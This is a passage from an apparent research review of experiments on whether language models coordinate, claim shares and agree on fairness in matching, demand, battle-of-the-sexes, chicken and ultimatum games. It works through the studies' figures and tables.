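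The models changed their answers sensibly when they had an incentive to match. Asked for any positive number, they most often said 7, and only 6% of answers were 1. With the incentive, 79% were 1, presumably because it is the first positive number. But the incentive did not help every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's match rate in self-play rose from 61% to 85%, while Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 89% to 79%. Claude had been giving nearly the same answers every time, and thinking about the partner led it to change them.

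Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised the match rate by less than 2 points. Instructions that gave the models personas with various ages and occupations had a larger effect, lowering the match rate. Agents working for different owners will also have different instructions.

People and models can each have a clear favourite answer and still fail to match each other. When asked to name a car manufacturer, with a reward for matching, models answered Toyota 98% of the time, while people's most common answer was Ford, at 47%. Two models would match 96% of the time and two people about 30%, but a person and a model would match only 23% of the time.

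Most of the models in these experiments are now well behind the frontier, but *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) shows that newer models also tend to give the same answers as each other. Parikh asked 105 models, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name one member of each of 96 categories, with no partner and no reward. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95% for tools. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where the two were compared.

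Agreement was much weaker in categories with no typical example. The most common country took 31% of answers and the most common virtue 23%. The wording of the prompt also affected the most common answer. When Parikh asked for a painter in one word, Picasso led with 59%, but without the word limit Vincent van Gogh came first. Two agents that would agree under the same prompt may therefore disagree if their owners ask for answers in different formats.

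### When two cues compete

Players find it harder to match when two good rules point to different options. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a set of levers. Both players earned a reward if they chose the same lever. One lever paid the highest reward, 1.01, and another had a big red arrow on it. The players had identical interests, but they could try to match by choosing either the highest payoff or the arrow.

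The researchers had five models write programs to play the game and then paired the programs. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six of its runs. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 switched between the two, which lowered the match rate.

In another of their games, one player sees a cat or a dog and can turn on a light, and the other must guess the animal. A correct guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The first player can instead give up 5 points to reveal the animal, which guarantees a net gain of 5. Since nothing connects the light to either animal, revealing the animal is the sensible choice with an unfamiliar partner. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 often used the light anyway. Gemini took "on" to mean cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each described its reading as natural.

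Alphabetical order was one source of such conventions. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German, so the same rule could lead agents reading the two versions to opposite conclusions.

Knowing that its partner was a copy made GPT-5.2 do worse here. Its rate of revealing the animal fell from about 75% to about 5%, and it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so its partner could learn nothing from the light.

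Results from newer models complicate the finding about reasoning. In the animal game, more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to reveal the animal more often, but it made Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini do worse. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Longer reasoning seems to help when a model uses it to work out that no convention exists, but to hurt when the model invents a convention instead.

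Copies of a model face a different problem when both players gain by choosing different options. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single-round games against themselves and told them that the other player was running the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a standard equilibrium. In the game that rewards different choices, several small open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 because the two copies kept making the same choice. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. The copies answered as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have given the stronger models a way to take different roles.

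The distinction matters for division because shared habits help two players when both need to ask for half, but not when one needs to ask for 70 and the other for 30.

### What matching can show about division

The tests show that models can choose the same answer in simple cases, an ability they would probably need to agree on a fair share. Models that agree on oak and Toyota will very probably also treat 50 each as the obvious way to divide 100, because 50 is a round number and the midpoint of the range, and an even split is the only division that treats the players alike.

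But a pure coordination game only requires players to recognise the obvious answer. A player that expects its partner to say "oak" does best by saying "oak" too. In a demand game, a player that expects its partner to ask for 40 does better by asking for 60 than by asking for half. Predicting a partner well can therefore help a player reach a fair division or exploit a cautious opponent. These tests give players no incentive to ask for more, unlike the bargaining-table games that Aharon and colleagues also ran.

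Experiments with people suggest that small differences between players' payoffs could matter a great deal, since ten cents upset coordination in Crawford's games. A model's score on the Nottingham questions does not measure how it would respond to such differences.

Matching tests can also make models look worse at division than they are. Two players who answer "a" and "e" fail a matching test completely, but two players who demand 45 and 50 out of 100 units have made compatible demands and waste only 5 units.

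The letter-naming test is a better guide to what happens when players' positions are unequal. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded models for naming the same letter of the alphabet, 50% of answers were "e", the most common letter in English, and 46% were "a", the first. Both are sensible focal points, but two answers drawn at random from the whole pool would match only 46% of the time. Unequal disagreement payoffs also produce two sensible answers, the equal split and the equal-surplus split, but here each player gets more under a different one.

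## Tests in which language models claim shares at the same time

Unlike the matching tests, a demand game gives players a reason to ask for more. Researchers have run two such games with language models, both over several rounds. In a third test, models claimed objects in a single round against people. The models mostly asked for moderate shares, but it is much less clear how often two models would make incompatible demands.

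### Twenty-five models and 100 tokens

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including a demand game over 100 tokens. Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% of the tokens on average, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%.

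These demands are cautious. Most people in Schelling's version claimed half, and asking for 40 instead of 50 is better only if enough opponents ask for more than half. Two Anthropic models that each asked for 41 tokens would leave 18 unclaimed, and two that each asked for 32 would leave 36.

The same models asked for more in the ultimatum game, where they offered the other player 40% to 50% and so proposed to keep at least half. A responder in that game sees the offer before deciding and loses money by rejecting it, whereas players in the demand game can't see each other's claims before choosing. Anthropic's models may therefore treat half as fair but ask for less in the demand game to be safe.

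Affonso also compared the models' demands with how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, public goods games and other tests of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation rates across the tests ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Demands in cross-play stayed within the same range whatever a model's cooperation rate, so Affonso suggests that cooperativeness and toughness in bargaining are separate traits.

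That conclusion is plausible in theory, but the evidence for it is weak. A player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma gives up points that defecting would have earned for certain, while in the demand game even a selfish player should ask for half if it expects the other to do the same. However, the four Claude models that cooperated about 70% of the time did not take part in cross-play, where the most cooperative model was Gemini 3 Flash at 56.8%. The comparison between companies suggests the opposite conclusion, since Anthropic's models cooperated more on average than OpenAI's and asked for less than OpenAI's newest ones.

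### Who played whom, and for how long

Affonso used two designs. In the first, 16 mostly cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, played each other, copies of themselves and simple programs. Affonso planned to repeat each pairing five times. In the second, nine stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only against programs, once each. The study therefore has no results for frontier models playing each other.

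A model's average demand against a program is hard to interpret without knowing what the program did. Asking for 40 is the best reply to a program that always asks for 60, but it forgoes 10 tokens a round against one that always asks for 50. The 32% to 41% range for Anthropic appears to combine models from both designs, so some of it may reflect good replies to particular programs.

The models could also learn from earlier rounds. Most games in the study ran for ten rounds, and Affonso does not list the demand game among the exceptions. Each model's prompt included the number of rounds it would play against the same opponent and the full history so far. Even a model's first demand, made without any history, could be an attempt to influence later rounds.

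### What an average demand can hide

Even in a single round, average demands reveal little about whether two players' demands are compatible. In each row of this table, the two players' demands average 45:

| How the two agents play | Impasse rate | Average total received, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both always ask for 45 | 0% | 90 |
| One always asks for 60, the other for 30 | 0% | 90 |
| Each asks for 60 or 30 with equal probability | 25% | 60 |
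| Each asks for 51 with probability 88%, otherwise for 1 | 77% | 11 |

The third pair fails when both agents ask for 60, which happens a quarter of the time. When both ask for 30, they leave 40 units unclaimed. The last pair is artificial, but it shows that claims can average below half even when most games fail.

A low impasse rate can be just as misleading, because two agents that always claim 35 of 100 units each never reach an impasse but leave 30 units unclaimed.

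An average over repeated rounds also doesn't show the order of events. Suppose two agents both ask for 60 in the first round, get nothing, and then ask for 50 in each of the remaining nine. Each agent's demands average 51, the top of Affonso's cross-play range, and only 10% of rounds end in an impasse. But that impasse occurs in the first round, the only one in which the agents had to predict each other from the game alone.

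Affonso also measured how much each model's demands varied within a match, but this doesn't show whether the two models' demands were compatible in each round. If two agents alternate between demanding 60 and 40, and one starts high while the other starts low, their demands add up to exactly 100 in every round. If both start high, they fail in every other round. The averages and the variation are the same in both cases.

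To count failures, researchers need both players' demands from the same round. Affonso's paper gives no impasse rates or opening demands for this game, but anyone could calculate them from the round-by-round choices in the public dataset. A complete dataset would include 600 opening rounds of this game between different models and 80 between copies of the same model. The actual number may be lower, because the paper reports 54,560 trials for the first design alone but only 51,906 for the whole dataset.

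Sinishaw and colleagues asked each copy of a model for the probability with which it would choose each action, and calculated the expected result from the two sets of probabilities. This method would give impasse rates directly for a demand game. Their games had up to ten actions, enough for a demand game with options of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, but they did not include one. A model's stated probabilities may also differ from what it does when it has to name a single amount.

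### Dividing a dollar

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) measured earnings instead of average demands. In the study, 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters played a demand game over $1 for five rounds. Each model played every other model and a copy of itself, for 276 pairs in total, and each pair played at least four times.

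The researchers tested whether models that process text in similar ways also cooperate better. They gave every model the same texts and scored how similar each pair's internal representations of them were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with higher scores earned more. Each player's predicted earnings were 14% to 30% higher at a score of 1 than at a score of 0, depending on which texts the researchers used.

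Two players who split every dollar equally would finish with $2.50 each. Potter and colleagues' regression results imply that the least similar pairs earned roughly $1.50 per player and the most similar about $1.85, or 60% and 74% of the money available. These estimates are rough because they combine figures from two slightly different regressions. If they are about right, the models lost a large part of the money even though they had four rounds to adjust to each other.

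Earnings reflect losses from both impasses and unclaimed money, so they are more informative than average demands, but they don't show how much each contributed. A pair that earned 60% of the money might have reached an impasse in two rounds out of five, or might have asked for 30 cents of the dollar each in every round.

Potter and colleagues tested whether similar models earn more simply because they make similar demands. They controlled for the gap between the two players' demands and found that internal similarity still predicted earnings. But the gap is a poor control. Demands of 60 and 40 cents are 20 cents apart and use up the whole dollar, while two demands of 60 cents are identical and earn nothing. Since the demands alone determine what the players earn, similar models must have made demands that fit together better. The sum of the two demands would be a better control.

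The effect also shrank when the researchers pooled all four cooperation games and accounted for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, split text the same way or differed in size. Similarity was still the strongest predictor, but going from the least to the most similar pair improved results by only 0.06 standard deviations.

After each round, the players saw each other's demands and reasoning. Reading an opponent's reasoning is close to receiving a message, so only the first of the five rounds was free of communication.

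### Claiming discs against people

Aharon and colleagues ran the clearest single-round test, adapting the bargaining table. They gave two open-weight models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, written descriptions of ten different boards. They then paired the models' choices with those that Dor Mizrahi and coauthors had recorded from 93 university students on the same boards.

In this version, each player assigns every disc to themselves or to the other player. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player earns its value. If both claim it or both give it away, they both lose 20% of its value.

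The original design for human players was harsher, since one contested disc cancelled the whole deal. The first of the ten boards had discs worth 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose one player claims two of the 3-point discs, the other claims the remaining 3-point disc and the 2-point disc, and both claim the 1-point disc. They earn 5.8 and 4.8 points under the 20% rule, but would both earn zero under the original rule. But the original rule didn't penalize players for leaving a disc unclaimed, so they lost less by being cautious.

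The mild penalty makes claiming attractive. Suppose a disc is worth v and the other player gives it up with probability p. Claiming it earns pv − 0.2(1 − p)v on average. Giving it up earns −0.2pv on average, because players are also penalized if both give it up. Claiming is better when p is greater than one in seven, so a selfish player should claim a disc unless the other player has at least a six in seven chance of claiming it too.

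Each player can assign k discs in 2ᵏ ways, so there are 2ᵏ × 2ᵏ = 4ᵏ joint strategies. (Aharon and colleagues give 2ᵏ⁺¹, which is correct only for a single disc.) The pure-strategy equilibria are the 2ᵏ joint strategies in which the players agree on every disc. With five discs, that is 32 out of 1,024, so players who chose at random would agree on the whole board about 3% of the time.

The researchers tested the models with no extra instruction and with four different ones. The "greedy" prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff, and the "cooperative" prompt told it to maximise the joint payoff. The "saliency" prompt told it to anticipate the other player's moves and prefer discs that player was unlikely to take. A fourth prompt listed the same four properties of focal points as in the matching tests. The average payoffs over all ten boards were:

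| Prompt | GPT-oss-20B | Its human partner | GPT-oss-120B | Its human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 28.5 | 18.8 | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| Greedy | 25.3 | 15.0 | 27.3 | 31.5 |
| Cooperative | 29.9 | 18.1 | 29.1 | 32.9 |
| Saliency | 24.3 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 33.3 |
| Four properties | 26.9 | 9.6 | 28.7 | 30.2 |

When neither model had an extra instruction, the larger one earned no more for itself than the smaller one, but its human partners earned 13 points more. It probably gave up more of the discs that people had claimed. Giving up such a disc saves the model only a small penalty, while the person gains its full value and also avoids a penalty.

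Both models earned less under the greedy prompt than with no instruction, and earned the most under the cooperative prompt. However, a simple program that claimed every disc earned 37.5 points against the same students, who earned −11.1. A model told to maximise its own payoff could have earned about 10 points more by doing the same. It may have claimed less because the prompt did not identify the other player. If both players had claimed every disc, each would have lost 20.8 points.

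The smaller model responded most to the saliency prompt, which advised it to think about the other player. Its human partners gained 7.6 points and it lost 4.2, so the advice mainly led it to concede. The list of focal properties instead halved its partners' earnings. With the larger model, no prompt changed either side's payoff by more than 2 points.

### How much of the table they agreed on

The payoffs also reveal how often the players agreed. Two players who claim everything each lose 20% of the total value, and since that loss was 20.8, the discs on the ten boards must have been worth 104 points altogether. If the players agree on a fraction s of this value, they earn 104s between them and pay penalties of 0.4 × 104 × (1 − s). Their combined payoff is therefore

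104(1.4s − 0.4).

Solving for s gives the following shares when the first player is a person, a model or a program and the second is a person:

| First player | Combined payoff | Share of value agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A program that claims every disc | 26.4 | 47% |
| GPT-oss-20B, no extra instruction | 47.3 | 61% |
| A person | 51.5 | 64% |
| GPT-oss-120B, no extra instruction | 60.6 | 70% |
| A program that gives each disc to the nearer player | 65.6 | 74% |

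Players who assigned discs at random would agree on 50% of them. The larger model coordinated with people somewhat better than people did with each other, but not as well as a one-line rule about distance. When the researchers swapped the roles, the gap widened to about 71% for the model and 81% for the rule.

Agreement on 70% of the value is a reasonable result when each disc counts separately, but it could be a poor one under the original rule, which cancels the whole deal if both players claim the same disc. Suppose that players disagree about each disc 30% of the time, independently, and that half of those disagreements are double claims. With five discs, 56% of games would have at least one double claim and end with no deal. This figure illustrates how much the penalty matters but is not a forecast, since players might be more careful if they knew about the rule.

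Longer reasoning again made little difference. With no extra instruction, the GPT-oss models earned 28.2 points at the low reasoning setting and 29.0 at the high one, averaged over the two sizes. Aharon and colleagues also tested larger Llama and Qwen models. Without an extra instruction, these earned slightly more than the GPT-oss models because they were less cooperative, but they earned less under the other prompts.

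The main limitation is that no model played another model. The students had made their choices years earlier and could not have guessed that the other player would be a language model. Two models that both assigned each disc to the nearer player would agree on every disc except those at equal distances, so they might do much better together than either did with people. They might also do much worse if both claimed every disc.

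### Do the models recognise the game?

Language models' training data probably includes many descriptions of these games. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) makes this point about an experiment that told its models they were in a "public goods game", a phrase they were likely to recognise from training. A model that recognises a demand game might remember that the usual answer is to split equally, or that most people ask for half.

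The tests above did little to prevent this. Affonso replaced the names of options with neutral letters such as J and F, which hides words like "cooperate" and "defect". But the choices in a demand game are numbers, and its rules are easy to recognise without names. Affonso also planned versions with cover stories but did not run them at scale. Aharon and colleagues began their prompt by naming the bargaining table and describing it as a tacit coordination game, which revealed the kind of problem the models had to solve.

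If two models recognize the problem and both remember "split it equally" from the same textbooks, they share a focal point, and their demands are as compatible as those of models that worked out the answer themselves. However, they may not recognize the same problem when it arises in their work.

A disguised version of the game, with a different story but the same payoffs, would test whether models' success depends on the standard game's familiar wording. For example, two agents could each reserve memory on a machine with 87 GB, and both of their jobs would crash if the reservations exceeded the total. Models that asked for half of 100 tokens in the standard game but not for half of the memory would be relying on the familiar wording. Researchers would need several such stories because people have different habits in different settings. An engineer might leave some memory spare as a precaution,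 and a model might copy that habit whether or not it recognised the game.

Another useful test would keep the familiar wording but change the numbers. One of Affonso's other games comes close. Players share a resource of 100 units and may each take up to 50, but if they take more than 70 in total, everyone gets nothing. With two players, this is a demand game over 70 units. Players who worked through the rules would each take 35, while players who gave the usual answer, half of the stated total, would take 50 and get nothing. Affonso reports the results only as part of each model's overall cooperation rate, so the published figures do not show how many players took 50.

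Some evidence suggests that models divide things equally out of habit. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents shared resources between projects with different needs. Although they could exchange messages, they requested identical amounts of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and in 48.8% of those rounds they could have reached a better outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made equal requests most often, in 15.9% of rounds, and GPT-5 Mini least often, in 10.7%. The habit can't be very strong if it appears in only one round in eight. Judging how much harm it did would also require knowing how often unequal requests led to poor outcomes.

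A capable model may recognise the demand game even when a new story disguises it well. Researchers could ask each model whether the task resembled a game it knew, and compare the demands of models that named the demand game with the demands of those that did not. They would have to ask after the model had made its demand, because the question could prompt it to think of the textbook answer.

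## Whether language models agree on who should get more

The battle of the sexes has no equal split, and in a demand game with unequal disagreement payoffs, the equal split is not the only plausible choice. To coordinate in either game, the agents need the same idea of who should get more. Researchers have tested language models on the battle of the sexes and have separately studied what models treat as fair.

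### GPT-4 and a partner that took turns

Akata, Schulz and colleagues ran an early test in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. The paper appeared in 2025, but its models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In their version of the battle of the sexes game, matching on one option gave the first player 10 points and the second 7, and matching on the other reversed the amounts. Each pair played ten rounds and saw all earlier choices.

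People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the options, starting with the one that gave GPT-4 more points. GPT-4 chose that option in every round. The two matched in five rounds and GPT-4 scored 50 points, but it would have scored 85 if it had alternated too. GPT-4 still did not alternate when the researchers changed the labels, cover stories and payoffs.

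GPT-4 could nevertheless predict the program's next move correctly from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 if it was only observing the game. When the researchers made it predict before choosing, it began to alternate in round 5 and matched in eight rounds, which would be worth 71 points. In games against 195 people, GPT-4 also matched more often when it had to predict first.

A single round has no pattern to predict, so the games between models are more relevant here. Llama 2 always chose the option that favoured the first player, whichever role it had. Two copies of Llama 2 therefore matched every time, while two copies of GPT-4 matched in 60% of rounds. GPT-4 and Llama 2 matched in all ten rounds when GPT-4 was the first player, and in none when Llama 2 was. A model that ignores its own payoffs can coordinate perfectly with its copy, but its success with a different model may depend entirely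 on which model has which role.

GPT-4o had similar trouble. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that when its agents could not exchange messages, they were almost completely uncoordinated at first and reached only moderate coordination in later rounds. Results also varied substantially with the language of the prompt.

### Newer models in a single round

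More recent models still often fail to coordinate in this game. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,535 single-round scenarios about risks from AI, 141 of which have the structure of a battle of the sexes. They tested 15 models in self-play and measured how often the two copies reached an outcome with the largest possible total payoff, which in this game means any matching pair of choices. The average was 47%, slightly below the 50% expected from tossing coins. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 68%, GPT-5.2 scored 40%, and GPT-5 Nano scored lowest at 23%.

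Sinishaw and colleagues, who also used self-play, found both better and worse results. On their scale, where 0 is the mixed equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the battle of the sexes. Gemma 4 e4B, a small model from Google, scored −0.88. With payoffs of 3 and 2, as in one of their examples, these scores mean that two copies of GPT-5.6 Luna chose the same option about 72% to 79% of the time, and two copies of Gemma about 6% of the time. The two copies of Gemma must nearly always have both insisted on their own preferred option or both given way.

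GPT-5.6 Luna may have done better than most of Cobben's models because it is newer and because its two copies knew which of them was Player 1. Cobben's scenarios were instead first-person stories written from each side, which gives two copies less to agree on.

### Why a pooled coordination score is a poor guide

Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes two versions of the battle of the sexes, with the same payoffs of 10 and 7 that Akata's team used. It reports a coordination rate, the share of rounds in which the players made matching choices, pooled over six games, with no separate figure for these two. All 25 models scored between 62% and 85%, and Affonso concludes that models behave alike when they need to coordinate.

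The other four games make this figure hard to interpret. In matching pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so two good players match half the time, and a higher rate doesn't mean they played better. In the two stag hunts, both players do best by matching on a risky option, but matching on the safe option counts just as much toward the figure. In the last game, the players try to find a focal point and have no conflicting interests.

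Suppose a model matches in every round of the stag hunts and the focal-point game, and in half the rounds of matching pennies. If all six games count equally, a pooled score of 62% means it matches only 11% of the time in the battle of the sexes, and a score of 85% means it matches 80% of the time. A model that matches there 48% of the time, the rate in the mixed equilibrium, would score 74%. The narrow range of pooled scores could therefore hide large differences in the one game where players must agree on who gets more.

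The frontier models' scores also may not reflect any view of who should get more, because these models played only against fixed programs. In the battle of the sexes, the programs either always chose one option or alternated, so a model can match a program by copying its earlier pattern.

### Giving way in chicken

The game of chicken is closer to the demand game than the battle of the sexes is. In chicken, each player either holds firm or gives way. A player does best by holding firm when the other gives way, but if both hold firm, they get the worst outcome. A demand game that allows only demands of 40 and 60 works almost the same way. In the battle of the sexes, by contrast, two players who both give way get nothing.

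Models do much better at chicken than at the battle of the sexes. In the 379 chicken scenarios that Cobben and colleagues tested, pairs reached an outcome with the largest total payoff 77% of the time. GPT-5.2 did so 91% of the time, though it matched in only 40% of its battle of the sexes games. Models that usually give way would produce this contrast, but the published averages do not show whether pairs failed in the battle of the sexes because both players conceded or because both insisted. The collision rate in chicken may also be well below 23%, because in some scenarios the total is smaller when only one player concedes than when both do, so some of the failures may be games where only one player conceded.

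Affonso provides more direct evidence of caution. The risk-taking index, based on how often a model held firm in chicken, was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models. If two such models chose independently at that rate, they would collide in less than 1% of rounds and both give way in at least 83%. This estimate is rough because the index combines results against different opponents over repeated rounds, but it is consistent with the low demands that many of these models made in the demand game.

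This caution prevents impasses only if models do not exploit it. Suppose that, in the version with demands of 40 and 60, the opponent asks for 60 9% of the time. Demanding 60 then earns 54.6 on average, while demanding 40 earns 40. A model that predicts a cautious opponent should therefore demand 60, and two models that both make this prediction will reach an impasse.

### Four ideas of a fair division

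Caution says nothing about which player a model thinks deserves more. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked models to divide goods fairly among other people. In one of their examples, two people divide three goods. The first person values them at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25. Four standards lead to four different divisions:

| Standard | First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each |
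|---|---|---|---|
| Equitability: both are equally well off | Good 3 | Good 1 | 35, 35 |
| Envy-freeness: neither prefers the other's share | Good 1 | Good 2 | 45, 40 |
| Maximin: the worse-off person gets as much as possible | Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45, 65 |
| Utilitarian: the total is as large as possible | Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80, 40 |

The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given to people in 2007. Each model answered each problem 100 times. People often chose equal outcomes even when this meant leaving something unused, but the models rarely did. In one problem, 33% of people chose the only division that left everyone equally well off, while the models chose it in only one of their 400 answers.

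In another problem, who should get more depends on the fairness standard. Three people each receive one good, worth 45, 40 and 45 to them, and 5 units of money are left. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45, and 55% of human participants chose this. GPT-4o did so in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2%, and the other two models never. But the third person values the first person's good at 50, so the division is envy-free only if the third person gets the money.

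The format of the question mattered a lot. When the researchers listed four or five divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems. Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still chose it less than 2% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude apparently preferred an equal division but had trouble working one out themselves, often because they handed out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most.

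That difficulty should not affect a demand game, because half of 100 is easy to find. The disagreement between the models is more worrying, because it remained when they all saw the same options. However, all four models are now old, and they were dividing goods between others. When the researchers gave a model one of the shares, it sometimes favoured itself and sometimes the others, whereas people answered much as before.

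### Offers that depend on the partner

The ultimatum game gives the model a stake in the outcome. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models propose divisions of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, and also asked for the smallest share each would accept. The averages were:

| Model | Share offered | Share kept | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 92% | 0.2% |
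| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 67% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 56% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 38% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 32% | 36% |

People typically offer a little over 40%. GPT-5 mini's offers were close to what theory predicts for selfish players, while Mistral and the smaller Llama offered more than half. These two models also used different standards in each role. Mistral kept 38% on average as the proposer but required at least 47% as the responder.

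Offers varied widely around these averages depending on the situation. The DeepSeek model offered people 27 percentage points more than it offered another AI, while Gemma offered people 24 points less. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 72 points less when advising a person than when playing for itself. The researchers also estimate, using a regression, that the DeepSeek model would offer another AI 54% of $10 but only 6% of $10,000. Two agents could therefore disagree on a reasonable share simply because their prompts describe the opponent, the stakes or who they are playing for differently.

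A generous offer is also weak evidence of a belief in fairness, because a proposer may give away 60% to avoid rejection without thinking the other player deserves that much. Araujo and Uhlig found that many of the models' explanations described rejection as the main danger and generosity as a way to avoid it. Such explanations do not reliably show how a model reached its answer, but these suggest the same caution as the results from chicken.

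### How two cooperative agents can fail together

Agents with different fairness standards can fail to coordinate even when neither is selfish. Stastny and colleagues, who call this normative disagreement, demonstrated it with small learning agents, not language models. Each agent learned to maximise a chosen measure of the players' welfare and to punish a partner who seemed to be defecting. One measure was the utilitarian total, and the other subtracted a penalty for inequality.

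In an asymmetric battle of the sexes, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. The first option gives the first player 4 and the second player 1, while the second option gives each player 2. The first is better by the utilitarian measure because its total is higher, and the second is better by the inequality-averse measure because its payoffs are equal. Two agents that use different measures therefore choose different options and get nothing. This can happen even when each agent chooses the option that is worse for itself, which occurs if the first player values equality and the second values the total.

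A symmetric game causes less trouble because any impartial standard treats its two matches alike. If both players can see a coin toss, they can use it to choose a match, which gives each an equal chance of the larger payoff. In the asymmetric game, the coin toss is just one more option. Its expected payoffs are 3 and 1.5, and their product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either match, so a player following Nash's solution would choose the coin toss over both.

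Stastny and colleagues then paired agents that had trained separately. In games with a single cooperative outcome, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents usually cooperated. In asymmetric bargaining games, pairs with the same welfare measure did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different measures did much worse.

One of these games took place on a grid, where the agents could collect some coins alone and others together. Collecting coins together benefited one agent more than the other. The highest possible score was 1. Pairs with the same measure scored 0.82 if both were utilitarian and 0.95 if both were inequality-averse. Pairs with different measures scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which measure.

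The most likely reason for this gap is that different standards clash only when each agent's standard favours that agent. A disadvantaged agent that cares about inequality collects some coins alone as compensation, and a utilitarian partner treats this as defection and punishes it. If the agents swap standards, the disadvantaged one claims no compensation, though the other would allow it. Likewise, in the 40-and-0 example, the players reach an impasse when the favoured player uses the equal-surplus rule and the other uses the equal split, but not the other way round.

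When one agent in the failing pair was willing to use either measure, the pair's score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. But a flexible agent ends up following its partner's standard, so a stubborn partner can exploit it. The flexible agent also has to see how its partner behaves before it can switch, which it can't do in a single-round game.

Language models are less consistent than these agents, which followed an exact formula. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) describes negotiations between language model agents aligned with various ethical frameworks. A utilitarian agent scored 5.17 on the measure that matched its own framework, while an agent aligned with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off, scored 5.54 on the same measure. Giving two agents the same principle may therefore not be enough to make their demands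 compatible.

### From standards to demands

Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game results may overstate how often models would reach an impasse when both sides must commit at once, because Affonso's results for Anthropic's models suggest that models ask for less in that setting. If each of Araujo and Uhlig's six models demanded the average share it kept in the ultimatum game, 11 of the 15 possible pairs of different models would make incompatible demands.

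Whether such caution is enough depends on how far apart the players' standards are. In the 40-and-0 example, the clashing fair shares are 70 and 50, so the players must reduce their demands by a combined total of at least 20 units to avoid an impasse. The table shows what happens if each player asks for slightly less than the share it considers fair. The middle columns assume that each player is equally likely to use the equal split or the equal-surplus split. The last column assumes that each player uses the rule that gives it the larger share.

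| Reduction by each player | Impasse rate, rule chosen at random | Average loss, rule chosen at random | Loss when each uses the favourable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 25% | 20 units | 60 units |
| 5 units | 25% | 27.5 units | 60 units |
| 10 units | 0% | 20 units | 0 units |

If players choose their rule at random, reducing each player's claim by 10 units prevents every impasse but saves nothing on average, because pairs who would have agreed anyway leave more unclaimed. Reducing claims by 5 units is worse than not reducing them, because it wastes value without preventing any impasse. But if each player uses the rule that favours it, reducing each claim by 10 units saves the whole surplus.

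A low impasse rate between generous models would therefore not show that they agree on who should get more. They might have incompatible standards but avoid impasses by asking for less than they consider fair. The disagreement would lead to impasses if an owner told their agent to bargain harder, or if one developer's next model were less cautious.

The favoured player can also be too generous. If it starts from an equal split and then gives up another 10 units, it asks for 40, which is no more than it would receive after an impasse.

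### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested different current models against each other in a single-round demand game with unequal disagreement payoffs. Such a test would need fairly few answers because, with one round and no messages, researchers can collect each model's demands separately and pair them afterwards, provided the prompt does not name the opposing model. If ten models each made 50 demands in each role, 1,000 answers for each set of disagreement payoffs would cover all 45 pairs of different models in both role assignments, as well as each model paired with itself.

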